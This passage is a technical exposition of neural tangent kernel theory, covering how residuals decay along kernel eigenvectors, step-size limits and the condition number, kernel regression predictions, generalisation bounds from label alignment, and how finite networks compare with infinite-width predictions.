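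One step of gradient descent with step size η turns the residual r into approximately (I − ηK)r. Let v_i be the eigenvectors of K, with eigenvalues λ_i. Each step multiplies the component of r along v_i by 1 − ηλ_i, so k steps multiply it by (1 − ηλ_i)^k. If the untrained network outputs zero, the squared error after k steps is

Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k) (v_i·y)².

Arora and colleagues prove that a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer follows this formula, with the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of M in place of those of K. The length of the residual stays within ε of the prediction at every step. They keep the initial output small by giving the hidden weights a standard deviation κ of order εδ/√n. A width of n⁷/(λ₀⁴κ²δ⁴ε²) is sufficient, which becomes n⁸/(λ₀⁴δ⁶ε⁴) with this κ. For a given κ, Song and Yang reduce n⁷ to n⁶ and replace the powers of 1/δ with logarithms.

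For the two inputs at 60 degrees, the eigenvalues of M are 2/3 and 1/3. Under gradient flow, the error decays like e^(−2s/3) for labels (1, 1) and like e^(−s/3) for labels (1, −1). With steps of size η = 1, each step multiplies these errors by 1/3 and 2/3 respectively. The labels (1, 0) are the average of (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their error has equal initial components in the two directions.

| Steps | Error left, labels (1, 1) | Error left, labels (1, −1) | Outputs, labels (1, 0) |
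|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 0.50 and 0.17 |
| 2 | 11% | 44% | 0.72 and 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 13% | 0.93 and 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 1.7% | 0.99 and 0.01 |

With labels (1, 0), the second output starts at its correct value of 0 but moves away from it, because the network learns the average of the two labels before their difference.

### The step size and the condition number

A component shrinks only if |1 − ηλ_i| is below 1. All of them shrink if and only if

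η < 2/λ_max,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of K. In the running example, the mean matrix puts this limit at 3. With η = 3.3, each step would multiply the (1, 1) component by −1.2, so the error would flip sign and grow by 20%. The sampled network with 100 neurons from the first section has a largest eigenvalue of 0.635 and therefore a limit of 3.15.

The best constant step size is 2/(λ_min + λ_max), because the error components for the smallest and largest eigenvalues then shrink at the same rate. Each step multiplies their sizes by (c − 1)/(c + 1), where c = λ_max/λ_min is the *condition number*. In the example, c = 2, and each step of size 2 divides the sizes of both errors by 3. When c is large, reducing these components to a fraction ε of their initial size takes about (c/2) log(1/ε) steps.

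This is why Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, use the condition number to measure trainability. They calculate how it changes with depth L in infinitely wide networks, mainly with tanh-like activations, and compare it with the network's predictions on new inputs when the labels have mean zero.

| Phase | Condition number in deep networks | Largest stable step size | Predictions on new inputs |
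|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | grows exponentially | roughly constant | still depend on the input |
| Critical | tends to (n + 2)/2, or (n + 3)/3 for ReLU | shrinks like 1/L | shrink like 1/L |
| Chaotic | tends to 1 | shrinks exponentially | shrink exponentially |

The critical ReLU value follows from the limiting matrix, which has 1 on the diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere. For n inputs, its eigenvalues are (n + 3)/4 and 3/4. For 1,000 inputs, the condition number is about 334 with ReLU and 501 with tanh.

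Good conditioning and good predictions conflict in very deep networks. In the chaotic phase, K approaches a multiple of the identity, which is ideal for fitting the labels. But when K is nearly diagonal, the gradients at different inputs are nearly orthogonal, so fitting one input barely changes the network's output at any other.

Xiao and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained networks across a 20 × 20 grid of weight variances and depths, with a step size of 0.1 × 2/λ_max. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network fitted its training images perfectly but scored about 10% on test images, which is chance. In the ordered phase, the deeper networks failed to fit the training images. The depths at which training and generalisation failed agreed with the calculated depths.

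The paper's test of the step size is less clear. It defines the limit as 2/λ_max, but networks of depth 10 became untrainable only above twice this value. The paper nevertheless describes this as the predicted result. The experiment supports a limit proportional to 1/λ_max but does not confirm the constant.

Measures of this kind can also help to choose an architecture before training. *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021) treats trainability as one of three properties that matter, along with generalisation and expressivity, which is how complex a function the network can represent. A low condition number alone is therefore not a reason to expect high test accuracy.

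### The trained function as kernel regression

The same linear equations determine the output on an input x outside the training set. Let K_x be the vector whose j-th entry is ∇f(x)·∇f(x_j). Under gradient flow, f(x) changes at the rate −K_xᵀr. If the network starts at zero and K stays fixed, r(s) = −e^(−Ks)y, and integrating gives

f_s(x) = K_xᵀ K^(−1) (I − e^(−Ks)) y.

As the training time s grows, this prediction tends to K_xᵀK^(−1)y, the formula for *kernel regression*. This method predicts a new label from the known ones using only a table of similarities between inputs. Stopping training early leaves the components with small eigenvalues partly unlearned.

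Suppose a new input lies halfway between the two inputs of the running example, 30 degrees from each. Both entries of K_x are about 0.361 at infinite width. The trained network outputs 1.08 at the new input if the labels are (1, 1) and, by symmetry, 0 if they are (1, −1).

Kernel regression requires more accurate concentration than convergence does. If K is within t of M in operator norm, the inverses can differ by as much as

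t/(λ₀(λ₀ − t)).

At the usual tolerance t = λ₀/2, the worst-case error in the inverse is 1/λ₀, as large as the norm of M^(−1). A network can therefore be wide enough to fit its training data and still make very different predictions from the infinite-width formula. Reducing the worst-case relative error to about 1% requires t = λ₀/100. Since t shrinks as 1/√m, the network must be 2,500 times as wide. Stopping training early, at time s, removes the dependence on λ₀, because e^(−Ks) and e^(−Ms) differ by at most st.

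Without paired neurons, the network starts at a random function f_0 instead of zero. Training corrects f_0 on the training inputs but leaves part of it at other inputs. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that in the infinite-width limit the trained outputs are jointly Gaussian, with an explicit mean and covariance at every training time. If only the output weights are trained, the final distribution is the Bayesian posterior, which comes from updating the distribution of the initial random function on the data by Bayes' rule. If all layers are trained, the final distribution is generally not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

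### Why true labels are easier to fit than random ones

Networks can fit randomly assigned labels, but more slowly than true ones. The projections (v_i·y)² can explain this difference because they depend on the labels, unlike the smallest eigenvalue. For random labels of ±1, each projection averages 1, so the labels are spread evenly over all eigenvectors, including those with small eigenvalues, which the network learns slowly. True labels can be concentrated on the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

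Arora and colleagues checked this on two classes of MNIST and two classes of CIFAR. For each task, they trained a ReLU network with 10,000 hidden neurons on 10,000 images, using η = 0.001. On both data sets, the true labels aligned well with the leading eigenvectors of M, while the projections of random labels onto the eigenvectors were close to uniform. Training was faster with true labels than with random ones, as the formula predicts, and it was extremely slow when the label vector was the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The network was far narrower than the theorem requires, so the qualitative prediction holds well outside the proven range.

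The same projections give a bound on the test error. In the linear approximation, training moves the weights by JᵀK^(−1)y in total, where J is again the matrix of gradients. The squared length of this movement is yᵀK^(−1)y. It is small when the labels align with large eigenvalues. Networks that have moved only a short distance from their initial weights form a restricted class of functions with limited ability to fit noise. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the output, Arora and colleagues show that the expected loss on new data is at most

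√(2yᵀM^(−1)y/n),

plus a term of order √(log(n/(λ₀δ))/n). The main term does not contain the width, and computing it requires no training.

For random labels of ±1, the average of yᵀM^(−1)y is the trace of M^(−1). The trace of M is n/2, so this average is at least 2n, and the quantity under the root averages at least 4. The bound is then useless, as expected, since no method can predict random labels. When Arora and colleagues randomised a growing share of the labels, their measure rose with the test error and nearly matched its trend.

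The bound is informative for simple targets. If y_i = (β·x_i)^p, where p is 1 or an even number, then √(yᵀM^(−1)y) is at most 3p|β|^p, however many inputs there are. For a linear target with |β| = 1 and 10,000 inputs, the main term is at most about 0.042. The theorem does not cover odd powers above 1 because the power series of the mean entry contains only the first power and even powers of x·x'.

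In Song and Yang's version of the theorem, the width grows like n¹⁴/κ², ignoring its dependence on λ₀. For 10,000 inputs, the n¹⁴ factor alone is 10⁵⁶.

### Explicit distances from the infinite-width prediction

Recent work bounds the gap between a trained finite network and its infinite-width counterpart more directly. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, study networks with one hidden layer in which both layers train by gradient flow. The weights start as standard Gaussians, and the activation and its slope are bounded and Lipschitz. They measure the gap by the *Wasserstein distance* W₂, the smallest root-mean-square difference between two random outputs over all ways of pairing their draws. For a fixed input and training time, they prove that

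W₂² is of order log m / m.

The distance itself is therefore of order √(log m/m), which is 1/√m up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.03 for 10,000 neurons and 0.004 for a million. The bound still holds for training times that grow polynomially with the width.

It also requires a minimum width that depends on λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of the mean matrix. For inputs of length √d, which the normalisation rescales to length 1, and labels of order 1, this width is of order n³/λ₀², up to a logarithmic factor. The result covers the distribution of the output over random initialisations, so it applies to the spread among independently trained networks as well as to their average.

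Zhou and colleagues obtain a bound for deep networks with smooth activations, using the uniform concentration of the tangent kernel over all pairs of inputs. After T steps of size η on the average loss, the mean squared difference between the network and infinite-width kernel regression stopped at the same time is at most of order

C^L d(ηT)⁴/m,

where C depends on the activation. The smallest eigenvalue does not appear, because the bound covers only a limited training time. For stochastic gradient descent with one random example per step, the exponent 4 becomes 5 and there is an additional error of order η.

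From this they derive guarantees on new data. The guarantees depend on two parameters: β > 0 measures how smooth the target function is relative to the kernel, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how rich the kernel's class of functions is. If 2β + γ exceeds 1, the expected squared error above the unavoidable noise is at most of order

n^(−2β/(2β + γ)),

up to logarithms and factors that depend on depth. This rate is *minimax-optimal*, which means that no method can guarantee a faster one for all problems with the same β and γ. Earlier near-optimal results for deep smooth networks applied to a linear combination of many small networks, whose number grew with n. Zhou and colleagues prove the rate for a single fully connected network.

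With β = 1/2 and γ = 1, the error falls like 1/√n, which is the optimal statistical rate. Gradient descent stops after about √n steps and needs a width of order d·n^(5/2). Stochastic gradient descent takes about n steps, roughly one pass through the data, and needs a width of order d·n³. For 10,000 examples in dimension 100, gradient descent would need an impractical 10¹² neurons, before counting constants and the factor C^L.

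### Comparing finite networks with their predictions

Much narrower networks can follow the linear prediction closely. In 2019, Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons on 256 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. The outputs, the training and test losses and even individual weights stayed close to the values calculated from the initial matrix. They also trained 100 tanh networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, on 128 examples. The mean and variance of the outputs followed the Gaussian prediction throughout training.

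The network's own initial matrix K gave better predictions than its infinite-width limit M. To see why, Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks of several widths m on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps. The change in K during training shrank roughly like 1/m, whereas the initial gap between K and M shrinks like 1/√m. In these networks, initial randomness was therefore a larger source of error than the change in K during training.

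They also trained a wide residual network with 1,024 channels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, alongside its *linearisation*, an approximation of the network that is linear in the weights around their starting values. The two learned at similar speeds and reached similar accuracy. The agreement was closer for wider networks and smaller training sets. With the cross-entropy loss, which is standard in classification, it could also break down late in training because some outputs grow without limit.

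Close agreement is easiest to get with small step sizes. The theorem of Lee and colleagues guarantees a gap of order 1/√m at all times if the step size η is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max). Practical training often uses larger steps and weight decay. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of such choices on CIFAR-10, using fully connected networks with three layers of width 2,048 and convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels.

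| Network | Better with small steps and no weight decay | Effect of other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | infinite width | averaging several networks closes the gap |
| Convolutional, flattened output | infinite width | weight decay with early stopping adds 10–15% and overtakes the kernels |
| Convolutional, average pooling | finite width | averaging several networks extends the lead |

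For fully connected networks, the shortfall came mainly from the random initial function, which averaging removes. Large step sizes and weight decay typically added one or two per cent each, although the effect of large steps varied greatly with the architecture. Regression with the mean feature matrix usually did better than regression with the mean tangent matrix, so a kernel that describes the training of all layers does not necessarily predict better.

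The initial matrix fails most clearly as a guide to training in networks with average pooling, which averages the features over all positions in an image. Xiao and colleagues calculated that pooling worsens the condition number at criticality by a factor equal to the number of positions, which is 1,024 for CIFAR-10. As this predicts, the linearised network trained extremely slowly. After more than 10 million steps, its training accuracy was still below 90% and its test accuracy was about 70%. The original network did better on both. Since both networks start with the same matrix, the original network's matrix must have changed during training in a way that improved the conditioning.

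With about 10,000 images, the pooled kernel's smallest eigenvalues fall below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. A width guarantee with λ₀ in the denominator then has no practical value, although λ₀ may still be positive in theory.

Guillen and colleagues note that Wenger and colleagues (2024) and Liu and colleagues (2025) also found considerable differences between finite networks and the infinite-width predictions.

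### The feature-learning objection

These failures support a broader objection. A network in the lazy regime uses the features it had at random initialisation, whereas practical networks are useful largely because they learn new ones. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019) argued that lazy networks may be too simple a model of realistic ones. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, makes a similar point about infinite Bayesian networks. The kernel of these networks depends only on choices such as architecture and weight variance, so the data cannot change how they represent their inputs. Aitchison adds that they perform considerably worse than the best finite networks.

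Whether features change in a very wide network depends on how the output scales with width. With the factor 1/√m, the neurons can fit the labels by moving very little, so the features barely change. In the mean-field scaling, with a factor of 1/m, the neurons have to move by order 1, so the tangent matrix changes substantially at every width. Yang and Hu later described a scaling for deep networks that also preserves feature learning as the width grows.

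The initial Gram matrix still concentrates under this change of scaling, which only multiplies it by a fixed factor at each width. But the assumption that the matrix stays close to its mean during training no longer holds.

Large step sizes can have a similar effect without any change in scaling. According to Lee and colleagues' 2020 paper, Lewkowycz and colleagues argued that a step size moderately above the stable limit moves even a wide network away from its starting region to one with lower curvature, where the same step size is stable. The linear theory therefore breaks down above the limit of 2/λ_max, but training may still succeed. This could explain why the networks of Xiao and colleagues remained trainable up to twice the calculated limit.

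Feature learning can also improve results in small, controlled problems. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* studies nested regression problems, in which the solution of one regression determines the loss of another. It proves error bounds for ReLU networks in the lazy regime, but in its experiments on synthetic data, networks outside that regime learned features and performed better overall.

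One reply to the objection is that the initial matrix always describes the start of training. At initialisation, the equation r' = −Kr is exact for any differentiable network, whatever its width and scaling. Guillen and colleagues make the same point by saying that the tangent kernel determines the network's evolution to first order in the learning rate. The more slowly K changes, the longer the initial matrix remains useful.

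That rate of change can also be computed at initialisation. Golikov and colleagues describe a chain of equations in which the residual and a third-order tensor determine the change in K, the residual and a fourth-order tensor determine the change in the third-order tensor, and so on. With the factor 1/√m, the third- and fourth-order tensors are of order 1/m, and the fourth-order tensor changes only at order 1/m². Three coupled equations, for the output, K and the third-order tensor, are therefore enough to compute the first correction to the infinite-width prediction. These orders of magnitude rest partly on a conjecture that Dyer and Gur-Ari proved in some cases. In the mean-field scaling, the higher-order tensors do not shrink with width, so there is no reason to stop the chain after three equations.

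Tsipory and colleagues show, in a result on training with noise, that convergence proofs do not always need a fixed matrix. Their result guarantees a low training loss but does not determine which function the network learns, so it gives no equivalent of the kernel regression formula.
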